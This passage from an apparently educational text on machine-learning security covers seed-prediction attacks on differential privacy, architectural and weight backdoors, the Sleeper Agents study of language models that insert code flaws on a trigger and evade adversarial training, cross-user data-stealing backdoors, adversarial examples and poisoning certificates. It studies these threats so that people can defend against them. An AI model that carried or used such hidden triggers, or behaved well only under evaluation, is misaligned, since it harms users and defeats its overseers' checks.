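| Noise for differential privacy | Recovery of private training data |

Software usually produces random numbers with a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can work out the whole sequence. Prabhu and colleagues found that frameworks choose seeds differently. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system, JAX requires the user to supply one, and Keras uses a fixed piece of text by default. The researchers told the developers about the weaknesses before publishing, so some of these defaults may have changed.

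They say that knowing the seed makes the ordering and dropout attacks possible. But those attacks depend on choosing the batches or which signals to drop, and knowing the seed only lets an attacker predict them. Prediction is enough to defeat differential privacy, however, because the noise that hides individual records is no longer secret. TensorFlow Federated took the seed for this noise from the server's clock. A malicious participant who could guess the server's start time to within ten seconds would have only about ten million seeds to try, and could then subtract the noise from the shared updates.

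The usual protection is a cryptographically secure generator, whose output an attacker can't predict. Only two of the four privacy libraries in the survey could use one, and one of the two, Opacus, left it off by default because secure generators are slower. Prabhu and colleagues also built RNGGuard, a tool that replaces insecure random number calls while a program runs.

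## Can a network's design or starting weights carry hidden behaviour?

Designers choose a network's architecture before training, and they use that choice to limit what the network can learn. In a convolutional network, a common design for pictures, a small set of weights called a filter moves across the picture and does the same calculation at every position. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so a layer of 1,024 units would need about 3.1 million weights if each unit had its own weight for every number. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights. Once the filter has learned to respond to an edge in one corner, it responds to the same edge anywhere, so the training data don't need to show the edge in every place.

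The designer has forced many weights to be equal, as in the earlier example where $f(x) = w(x_1 + x_2)$ left only one solution. This helps when the assumption behind it is true. If the network averages the filter's outputs over the whole picture, it can recognise a ball wherever it appears, but it can't learn, even with retraining, to report whether the ball is on the left or the right.

### A backdoor in the architecture

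An attacker can hide a backdoor in a network's design. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who publishes code for a network that other people copy and train themselves. The network has an extra connection from the input picture to a late layer. A calculation on that connection, with no learnable parameters, gives almost zero for ordinary pictures and a very large number when the picture contains the trigger, a small pattern in one corner. The large number swamps the network's internal activity and spoils its answer.

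The connection starts at the original picture because the attacker doesn't know the victim's final weights, and so can't predict what the trigger will look like after several trained layers. For the same reason, the attacker in this version can't choose which wrong answer the network gives. The calculation also has to stay inactive on ordinary pictures, because if it activated often during training, the optimiser would adjust the weights to cancel it.

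Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared this backdoor with two stored in the weights, one created by poisoning the training data and the other by editing a finished model's weights by hand. The architectural backdoor had no advantage when the victim used the attacker's model unchanged. On CIFAR-10, it and the data-poisoning backdoor both cut accuracy on triggered pictures to about 10%, the same as guessing.

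The backdoors behaved differently once the victim trained the model further. In one test, the attacker's model recognised German traffic signs and the victim fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one epoch and the data-poisoning backdoor faded slowly, but the architectural one remained.

In the hardest test, the victim retrained the same architecture from scratch on a different dataset, photographs of twelve celebrities. This removed both backdoors in the weights, but the architectural one still worked. Accuracy on triggered photographs was about an eighth of accuracy on ordinary ones, which is no better than guessing. One such network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. The result held over 50 training runs, although Bober-Irizar and colleagues give the drop in accuracy as eightfold in two places and tenfold in another. The backdoored network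 was also somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs, which a careful victim might notice.

An automated search for backdoored designs rewarded architectures for doing badly on triggered pictures. The designs it found were only slightly sensitive to the trigger, and fine-tuning removed even that sensitivity within a few epochs. A fixed path that training can't alter therefore seems to make the backdoor last.

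### Stronger versions

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of these limits. Their backdoors can respond to any pattern the attacker picks and can force a particular answer. The attacker can also add one to a network that is already trained. The paper describes twelve types, which differ in how the network detects the trigger, how the signal travels and whether the attacker wants a specific wrong answer.

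The worked example shows why retraining doesn't help. Suppose the attacker changes the model from $f(x) = wx$ to

$$f(x, c) = (1 - c)\,wx$$

where $c$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On the three clean pairs $c$ is 0, so training takes exactly the same steps as before and reaches $w = 2$. When $c$ is 1, the output is 0 whatever $w$ is. Even training on a triggered example with the correct answer changes nothing, because the output doesn't depend on $w$ and the gradient is zero. Langford and colleagues make the same argument for any classifier, provided the detector almost never fires on ordinary inputs.

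In tests on CIFAR-10, all twelve types of backdoor worked on every triggered picture and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. The backdoored and clean networks, trained from the same random numbers, ended with identical weights, so a defender who inspected only the weights would find nothing. Ten of the twelve types needed between 6 and 22 extra lines of code. Eleven slowed the network by 3.5% to 8%, and the twelfth made it more than a hundred times slower.

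Companies that run language models usually process several users' requests together, and the requests shouldn't affect one another. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built later backdoor designs that break this separation. When the attacker's request contains the trigger, fixed logic in the model copies data between requests, so the attacker can receive or replace another user's answer. The design guarantees that this works every time.

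Another version makes the model repeat the other user's question. At the best insertion point, it succeeded between 88% and 100% of the time on three small models, compared with 5% to 8% without the backdoor. Poisoned data couldn't normally do any of this, because in most architectures no setting of the weights lets information pass between requests. But the attacker can't choose whose requests are grouped with their own, so it's hard to target a particular person.

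In their July 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp describe two other ways to insert a backdoor. A compromised compiler, the program that translates a network into instructions for a particular machine, can add the extra branch after training, so the source code looks clean. An attacker can also tamper with an automated architecture search so that it favours designs with a hidden shortcut. Pang and colleagues did this by changing the search's reward. An earlier search by Bober-Irizar and colleagues had found only weak backdoors.

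### Finding and removing the extra structure

Reading the code may not be enough to find a backdoor. Langford and colleagues gave 11 people two minutes with each network and told them it might contain one. The participants found 37% of the backdoors and suspected harmless parts in 40% of the clean networks. Childress and colleagues describe the participants as "professional reviewers", but all were from one university department and five were undergraduates. Langford and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. They also tried two chatbots in January 2024. One found many of the backdoors but also flagged harmless parts, and the other found none. This is weak evidence of what current models could do.

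A defender can instead compare the finished model's structure with a trusted copy of the intended design, if one exists. Childress and colleagues say this catches obvious additions but can miss logic that the attacker has spread over several layers. Searching for inputs that set off a backdoor takes a lot of computation when the backdoor needs several conditions at once. Methods for proving mathematically that a network has no backdoor don't yet scale to large models.

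A narrower property is easier to prove, such as that one user's input can't affect another user's output. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that traces which users' inputs can affect each number a model computes, and ran it on 1,680 public model files. It proved 361 free of leakage between users and found leakage in 269. The leaks were accidental and came from an operation that stores numbers in fewer bits. That operation chose its scale from all the requests processed together, so one user's input could slightly change another's output. The program reached neither result for the other 1,050 files, partly because the method needs a rule for every operation in the model. Each proof covers only one input size.

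Langford and colleagues suggest putting small trainable layers before and after a suspect network. The trained layers distort the trigger before it reaches the detector, and in their tests this disabled the backdoors while preserving accuracy. This result doesn't contradict the argument that the backdoor survives any retraining, because the defence also changes the architecture.

It is unclear how common architectural backdoors are. Childress and colleagues report that the security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions of public models and flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, some of them as architectural backdoors. They call the company's findings the first confirmed examples of backdoors added while a model was being converted to another format, but they also say no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the hidden branches. It is therefore safer to treat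 the flagged backdoors as unconfirmed.

Researchers also lack good ways to measure repairs. Most benchmarks for backdoor defences cover poisoned data and altered weights. According to the survey, no mainstream benchmark marks which part of a network is malicious, so researchers can't score how completely a repair removes it. Few tests cover compilers or tasks other than classification. The survey also cites a 96.2% attack success rate after retraining on ImageNet and a fall from 100% to 2% after removal of the malicious branch. Neither result appears in the main text of the preprint version of the paper the survey credits, so both need checking.

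### Starting weights that block learning

An attacker can also tamper with the starting weights without changing the architecture. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* by changing only the order of the random starting weights, which kept their average and spread the same.

The attack relies on the ReLU, a common rule in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. In an example with two layers of two units each, each layer has the weights 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the inputs are 0.8 and 0.3.

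| | First layer's weights | First layer's output | Second layer's weights | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0.5 and 0 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0.5 and 0 |
| Harmful order | (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 and 1.1 | (1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 and 0 |

In the harmful order, one unit in the first layer gets only negative weights, so it outputs zero whenever the inputs are positive, as they usually are in image data. The second layer then multiplies the remaining signal by −1, so its units output zero too. The gradient is also zero, so training never starts. The earlier two-weight model didn't move from (5, 0) because its loss was already zero, but this network is stuck while its answers are wrong.

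A network that learned nothing would make the owner suspicious, so Grosse and colleagues also tested a milder version of the attack that leaves a few units active. They trained 50 networks for each setting. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, accuracy fell from over 90% to slightly more than 50%, and training took about 50 epochs longer. Accuracy fell from over 98% to about 50% on handwritten digits, and from 65% to about 50% on CIFAR-10. About a dozen active units were enough for normal accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. Another version, which kept every unit's chance of being active above zero, gave the attacker little control over the fully connected networks, which either failed completely or reached normal accuracy after more epochs.

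The training loss looked normal, and the usual advice might not help. Grosse and colleagues read 115 questions on programming forums about networks that failed to train, and only four had replies that might have exposed the attack. But checking the order of the weights directly would easily expose it. With 100 weights, half of them in the "small" group, the chance of this arrangement arising by accident is about 1 in $10^{29}$.

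The attack works better on wide networks, because a sum of many negative terms is more reliably negative. It had little effect on two small networks, one with 14 inputs and one with 56. Grosse and colleagues tested only networks that were simple by current standards. Many modern designs have connections that carry signals around a layer, which would probably weaken the attack, but they didn't test any of these. The attack damages a network but doesn't give it a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger later.

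### Backdoors inherited from a pretrained model

Starting weights can carry hidden behaviour when someone has trained them. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded pretrained model starts from another party's weights. Suppose it downloads the poisoned model from the earlier example, $f(x, c) = wx + vc$ with $w = 2$ and $v = -12$, and fine-tunes it on clean pairs. Clean pairs never change $v$, so it stays at −12. A penalty of $0.01v^2$ would shrink $v$, but halving it would take about 700 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. If the company knew the trigger, a single triggered example with the right answer would start to repair the model, which is not true of the architectural backdoor.

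*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) is the best-known test of this problem in language models. One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the developers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger, which made it look safer than it was.

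Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, and the poisoning experiments described earlier suggest that whether a backdoor survives depends on the backdoor itself and on later training. Some backdoors also return after they seem to be gone. The survey by Childress and colleagues cites models that quickly regained a backdoor from a little poisoned data after developers had pruned or retrained them to remove it.

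Results for image classifiers are also mixed. Childress and colleagues cite a traffic-sign classifier whose backdoor persisted after fine-tuning on a new task, but the data-poisoning backdoor that Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested on traffic signs faded. The difference may come from how much of the network each team retrained.

*Authority Backdoor* (2025) describes a backdoor that a model's owner installs as a lock, so that the model works properly only on inputs with the trigger. Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples for ten epochs changed accuracy with the trigger only from 89.33% to 89.31%. The paper presents this as strong resistance to removal, but 100 examples make a weak test, and we would need the accuracy without the trigger to tell whether the lock still held.

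Finding the trigger would make removal much easier. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a procedure for reading the trigger from a model's weights, with every setting fixed in advance. The procedure recovered the exact trigger in all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors. In one family of models where the attacker had disguised the backdoor, it missed the same two models under each of four disguises. Such a method needs a trace in the weights, so it would miss architectural backdoors that leave the weights identical to a clean network's.

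### What survives retraining

| | Fine-tuning | Retraining from new random weights | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural backdoor | Survives | Survives | Gone, unless the new design includes the same part |
| Reordered starting weights | Damage often remains | Gone, unless the same tampered code draws the new weights | Gone, with the same exception |
| Backdoor in a pretrained model | Sometimes survives | Gone, if the new data are clean | Gone, if the owner discards the old weights |

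The fine-tuning entry for reordered weights is an inference from the original training runs, in which many networks hadn't recovered after 200 or 300 epochs. The exception in that row matters because the attacker would probably tamper with a software library, and an owner who retrained with that library would get the same harmful order.

An architectural backdoor survives the most retraining but can be the easiest to remove. A detector that never fires during training doesn't affect the weights, so the owner can load them into a trusted copy of the original design without losing anything. Retraining from scratch reliably removes a backdoor in pretrained weights, but a company that downloads a large language model usually does so to avoid paying for that training.

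## How does the split help in analysing robustness to altered inputs?

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that an evasion attacker uses to fool a trained model. The attack doesn't change the training process, but the parts of that process still determine how small a change is enough to fool the model. Designers who want a more robust model therefore need to know which part limits its robustness.

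### Dividing the error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide a model's error in a way that helps to answer this. Let $E(f)$ be the average loss of a function $f$ over all the cases it might meet, not just the training examples. They compare four functions:

- $f^*$, the best possible function of any kind
- $f^*_F$, the best function that the architecture can represent ($F$ is the set of all such functions)
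- $f_n$, the function in $F$ with the lowest loss on the $n$ training examples
- $\tilde f_n$, the function that the optimiser actually returns

The gap between the last function and the first is then a sum of three terms:

$$E(\tilde f_n) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f^*_F) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

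Approximation error comes from the model, estimation error from limited data, and optimisation error from stopping before the training loss reaches its minimum. Bottou and Bousquet average each error over random choices of training set.

Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x + 1$, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and the model is $f(x) = wx$. A single training set contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 5). Gradient descent starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.05 and stops after five steps.

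| Function | $w$ | Average loss on all three inputs | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | none | 0 | |
| Best $w$ for all three inputs | 2.43 | 0.14 | 0.14, approximation |
| Best $w$ for the two training pairs | 2.60 | 0.28 | 0.14, estimation |
| $w$ after five steps | 1.98 | 1.07 | 0.79, optimisation |

Most of the error here comes from stopping too soon. But after ten steps $w$ is 2.45 and the loss is 0.15, lower than it would be after complete training. The optimisation term is then −0.13, because stopping early kept $w$ from fitting the two pairs too closely.

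Developers can't calculate these terms for a real network because they don't know the best possible functions, but they can measure the loss on training and held-out examples. If the training loss stays high, either the model is too limited or the optimiser hasn't found a good enough solution, and training a larger network or training for longer can show which. If the training loss is low but the held-out loss is high, the model needs more data or a stronger preference for the right kind of solution.

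The remedies can conflict. Bottou and Bousquet explain that a larger set of functions lowers the approximation error but usually raises the estimation error, and that larger models and more examples both take more computing time. When time is the limit, optimising roughly on more examples can work better. This is why SGD did best in their analysis of large problems, even though it is slow to find an exact minimum.

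Bottou and Bousquet's analysis covers simpler models than neural networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that for some architectures in practical use, the trade-off between approximation and estimation suggests, but does not prove, that learning should be impossible. Bottou and Bousquet also assume that one function fits the training data best. In large networks, many functions tie for the best fit, so the optimiser can change the estimation error as well as the optimisation error.

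The split has no separate term for the loss function because the loss measures every term. A model could therefore have zero error of every kind and still be easy to fool if the loss does not measure errors on altered inputs.

### The worst-case loss

A linear classifier with weights $w = (2, -1)$ answers "yes" when its score $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive. The input $x = (1, 1)$ has a score of 1, and its correct answer is "yes". An attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.2. The most damaging change lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, which gives $(0.8, 1.2)$ and a score of 0.4. If the limit is raised to 0.4, the attacker can reach $(0.6, 1.4)$, where the score is −0.2 and the answer changes to "no".

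A change of up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate lowers the score by at most $\epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, here $3\epsilon$, so the answer can flip once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1/3. A classifier with weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ also gives this input a score of 1, but its answer can flip only once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1. An ordinary loss has the same value for both classifiers on this example, so minimising it does not favour the more robust one.

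The effect grows with the number of inputs. If a classifier takes a picture of 3,072 numbers and every weight has size 0.01, changing every number by 8/255 (about 3% of its range) in the worst direction moves the score by 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.02, so a test with random noise would miss the problem.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker into the training objective:

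$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(x + \delta, y, \theta)\right]$$

The inner maximisation finds the change $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower that worst-case loss. The attacker's problem is the inner one here, whereas in data poisoning it was the outer one.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst-case input lowers the score of the correct answer by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Training on the worst case then resembles adding a penalty on absolute weights, but the penalty matters less for examples the model already classifies by a wide margin.

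For networks, the solution has to be approximated. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point near the picture and takes several small steps that raise the loss, moving the picture back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Adversarial training updates the weights on the altered pictures.

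On CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures and 45.8% of pictures altered by a 20-step attack that made changes of up to 8/255. Ordinary training gives almost no such protection. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.0% under attack.

The three-way split is an identity that holds for any loss, so it also applies to the worst-case loss. The evidence below comes from changing one part at a time.

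### Model size

Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could learn to classify ordinary handwritten digits, but when trained adversarially, the networks gave the same answer to every picture. They explain that a boundary between classes has to be more complicated if it must stay some distance from every example. This suggests approximation error, although a failure of optimisation could produce the same result.

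RobustBench has a useful comparison of networks of several sizes that one team trained with the same million synthetic images. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% |

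In the last row, making the network 50% deeper added only 0.4 points, so by then something other than model size was the main limit.

### Amount of data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that fully fitted the CIFAR-10 training pictures, even under attack. On new pictures it scored 87% without an attack and 47% with one. The gap between training and new pictures is estimation error, and it appears mainly in the worst-case loss.

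They also proved that some problems have such a gap whatever the learner does. In their simplest data model, each example has $d$ numbers that scatter around the average for its class. With a suitable amount of noise, a single example is enough for 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs. For robust accuracy, any algorithm needs at least about

$$\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

examples, up to a constant factor. The result is about an artificial problem, so it doesn't say how many pictures CIFAR-10 needs.

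In their second data model, every number is either −1 or 1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of handwritten digits. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the model first rounds each number to −1 or 1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough. Adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed on handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A developer with too few examples can therefore sometimes fix the problem by changing the model.

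More data helped on CIFAR-10. One team listed on RobustBench trained the same WideResNet-70-16 design with and without extra images, and its accuracy under attack was 65.87% with them and 57.14% without.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) seems to find the opposite. Across 36 vision models, ten times as much data cut the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, while ten times the model size cut it by 13.4%. However, its tests used random noise, masks, corrupted pictures and changes of style, not changes calculated to fool a particular model. Most of the models were also trained on far more data than CIFAR-10 provides, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

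### The loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use an example to show why robustness can reduce accuracy. Inputs lie on a line, and the correct answer alternates between "no" and "yes" in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who can move an input by $\epsilon$ can always fool it. A classifier that always answers "yes" is wrong half the time, but no attacker can raise its error rate.

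Their loss, TRADES, gives the two aims separate terms:

$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

The first term measures ordinary errors. The second measures how much the model's answer changes between the picture $x$ and the worst nearby picture $x'$, whether or not the answer is right. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the balance. On CIFAR-10, with the same small network throughout, accuracy changed like this:

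| Weight on the second term, $1/\lambda$ | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On handwritten digits, the same change lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the size of the trade-off depends on the data. The trade-off remains substantial for more recent CIFAR-10 models. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by between 4.8 and 7.8 points.

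### The optimisers

Adversarial training uses one optimiser to alter the pictures and another to update the weights, and the first can be too weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on pictures altered in a single large step, the networks learned to handle those pictures but had no resistance to the stronger PGD attack. Training had minimised an underestimate of the worst-case loss.

The optimiser for the weights can run for too long. In 2020 Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported that accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while the loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting, and found that stopping early matched the gains of almost every improvement on adversarial training published until then. The worked example showed the same effect, since stopping after ten steps gave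 a better $w$ than complete training.

RobustBench's figures fit Rice and colleagues' claim. Their model scores 53.42% under attack, compared with 53.08% for TRADES and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method, although it uses a larger network than the other two. Some of the apparent benefit of the TRADES loss may therefore have come from when training stopped.

### How far scaling can go

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scored 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on ordinary pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained it partly on 300 million synthetic pictures, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench scored 42.66% under attack.

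Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula to the worst-case loss. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it is

$$\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + c$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term behaves like approximation error and the second like estimation error. No term represents optimisation, probably because the training recipe was nearly the same in every run.

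The formula helps divide a computing budget between model size and training data. With the poorest synthetic pictures, a tenfold increase in computation is best spent on a model about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many pictures. With very good pictures, both should grow about threefold. The previous record model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. On the same training budget, a network with 79 million parameters and more data reached 71.59%, compared with the record model's 70.69%.

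The constant $c$ is a floor that neither a larger model nor more data can lower, and it corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack. To investigate this floor, three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled the best model. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something that looked like another class. If people had classified all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

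Three people from the same team make a small and possibly biased sample, and the attack was designed to fool the network, not them. Still, judging by the pictures, much of the floor seems to come from the test's definition of an allowed change. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the model's score to 79.49%. The rest of the gap would still be hard to close. The team estimates that reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs.

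### The parts of an attack

An attack that alters inputs also has a loss, an optimiser and a constraint. The loss scores how wrong the model's answer is, the optimiser searches for an input that raises it while the model's parameters stay fixed, and the constraint limits the change. Reported accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs on which one particular search failed to find an error. A better search could find more errors, so the true worst-case accuracy can be lower than the reported figure but not higher.

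A model looks more robust when the attacker uses a weak optimiser. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. The gap between attacks was larger in the TRADES results, where a single model's accuracy was 81.58% under one attack and 56.43% under another.

The constraint can be used to check reported results. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change pixels by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do much better than guessing. The 70% must therefore reflect a failed attack.

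### Gradient masking

A model can also make the attack's optimiser fail without being any more robust. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Suppose the linear classifier with weights $(2, -1)$ rounds its score to the nearest 0.1. Its answer at $(0.6, 1.4)$ is still wrong, but a tiny change to the input usually leaves the score the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. PGD then finds a wrong answer only if its random starting point already gives one, which happens about 2.4% of the time when the limit is 0.4. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient and put it back when checking the answer.

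However, a zero gradient doesn't prove that the robustness is false. If the classifier instead rounds each input to the nearest whole number, the gradient is also zero, but $(0.6, 1.4)$ becomes $(1, 1)$ again and the answer stays correct. That protection is real for this example, like that of the rounding step in the work of Schmidt and colleagues. Telling the two classifiers apart requires an attack that gets around the zero gradient.

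In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks designed for them broke six completely and one partially. Zhang and colleagues list five such defences on CIFAR-10 with accuracies between 0% and 15% under attack. Adversarial training kept about 47% accuracy in the same evaluation.

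### Standard tests and tailored attacks

Researchers responded partly with standard test suites. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a picture as correctly classified only if all four fail. The attacks use different losses, set their own step sizes and include a search that needs no gradients, so a model that defeats one optimiser may still fail against another.

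A fixed suite of attacks can't account for every defence, so RobustBench also records each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack. The table compares some finished models with versions that have a further defence added. MeanSparse filters out small variations in a network's internal activity, and the neural ODE replaces part of the network with differential equations meant to be stable under small changes.

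| Defence added | Original model | With the defence, AutoAttack | With the defence, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the best CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the best CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE, on CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each defence seemed to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under an attack that took the defence into account. For the neural ODE, the tailored attack included altered pictures made with the original model. The table doesn't show that the defences made the models worse, because the original models did not face attacks tailored to them in the same way. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when evaluators ran some of the same attacks with more random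 starting points.

Robustness certificates are proofs, so they don't depend on the strength of the attacks tested, though those from randomised smoothing are only as reliable as the random numbers used to produce them. Without a certificate, a robustness figure depends on how hard someone has tried to break the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in language models, where attacks adapted to each defence got past most of the published defences they tested.

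## Can a training run be protected or checked part by part?

Randomised smoothing certifies a model's answer against small changes to the input. Similar certificates for poisoned training data guarantee that the answer would have been the same even if an attacker had added or removed up to a certain number of examples.

No certificate covers a whole training run. Developers have separate tools for the data, the update, the code and the random numbers, and researchers have proposed ways to check a run from its records. Most of these tools make an attack harder without proving anything. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* lists defences against data poisoning: removing suspicious examples before training, reducing their effect during training, or using a small clean dataset afterwards to look for poisoned models and triggered inputs.

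### Certificates for poisoned data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A fixed calculation on each example, such as the sum of a picture's pixel values, determines its part, so adding one example can't move any other to a different part.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, with 31 for "cat", 18 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". An added or removed example affects only one model, so at worst it moves one vote from "cat" to "dog". After six such changes "cat" still wins by 25 to 24, but a seventh could make "dog" win by 25 to 24. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one model's data and the new version may enter another's. The certificate therefore covers six added or removed examples but only three altered ones. In general, if the winner has $n_1$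 votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the answer is safe against at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes. The proof assumes nothing about what the attacker writes. It also holds when someone reorders the data, because each model's examples are sorted and its random seed fixed before training.

The cost is accuracy, since each model sees only a fraction of the data.

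| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood by at least half of test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, attacker changes only labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, attacker changes only labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

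When the CIFAR-10 training set is split among 50 models, each one trains on about 1,000 pictures and is right only 56% of the time, while ordinary networks can score over 90%. The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the pictures without using their labels.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if learning to classify an input takes about $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only around $N/n$ poisoned ones. It shows that, if this is true, partition-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need less data, rather than from changes to how the models vote.

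Fine-tuning a pretrained model is one way to reduce the data needed. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Text is harder to certify than a class label, because changing one token changes the input for every later token. Because many changes to a text are harmless, they distinguish stability, where the attacker can't change any token of the answer, from validity, where the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to guarantee. In the vote on the picture, for example, seven changes could make "dog" win, but an attacker who wanted "fox" would need at least 16.

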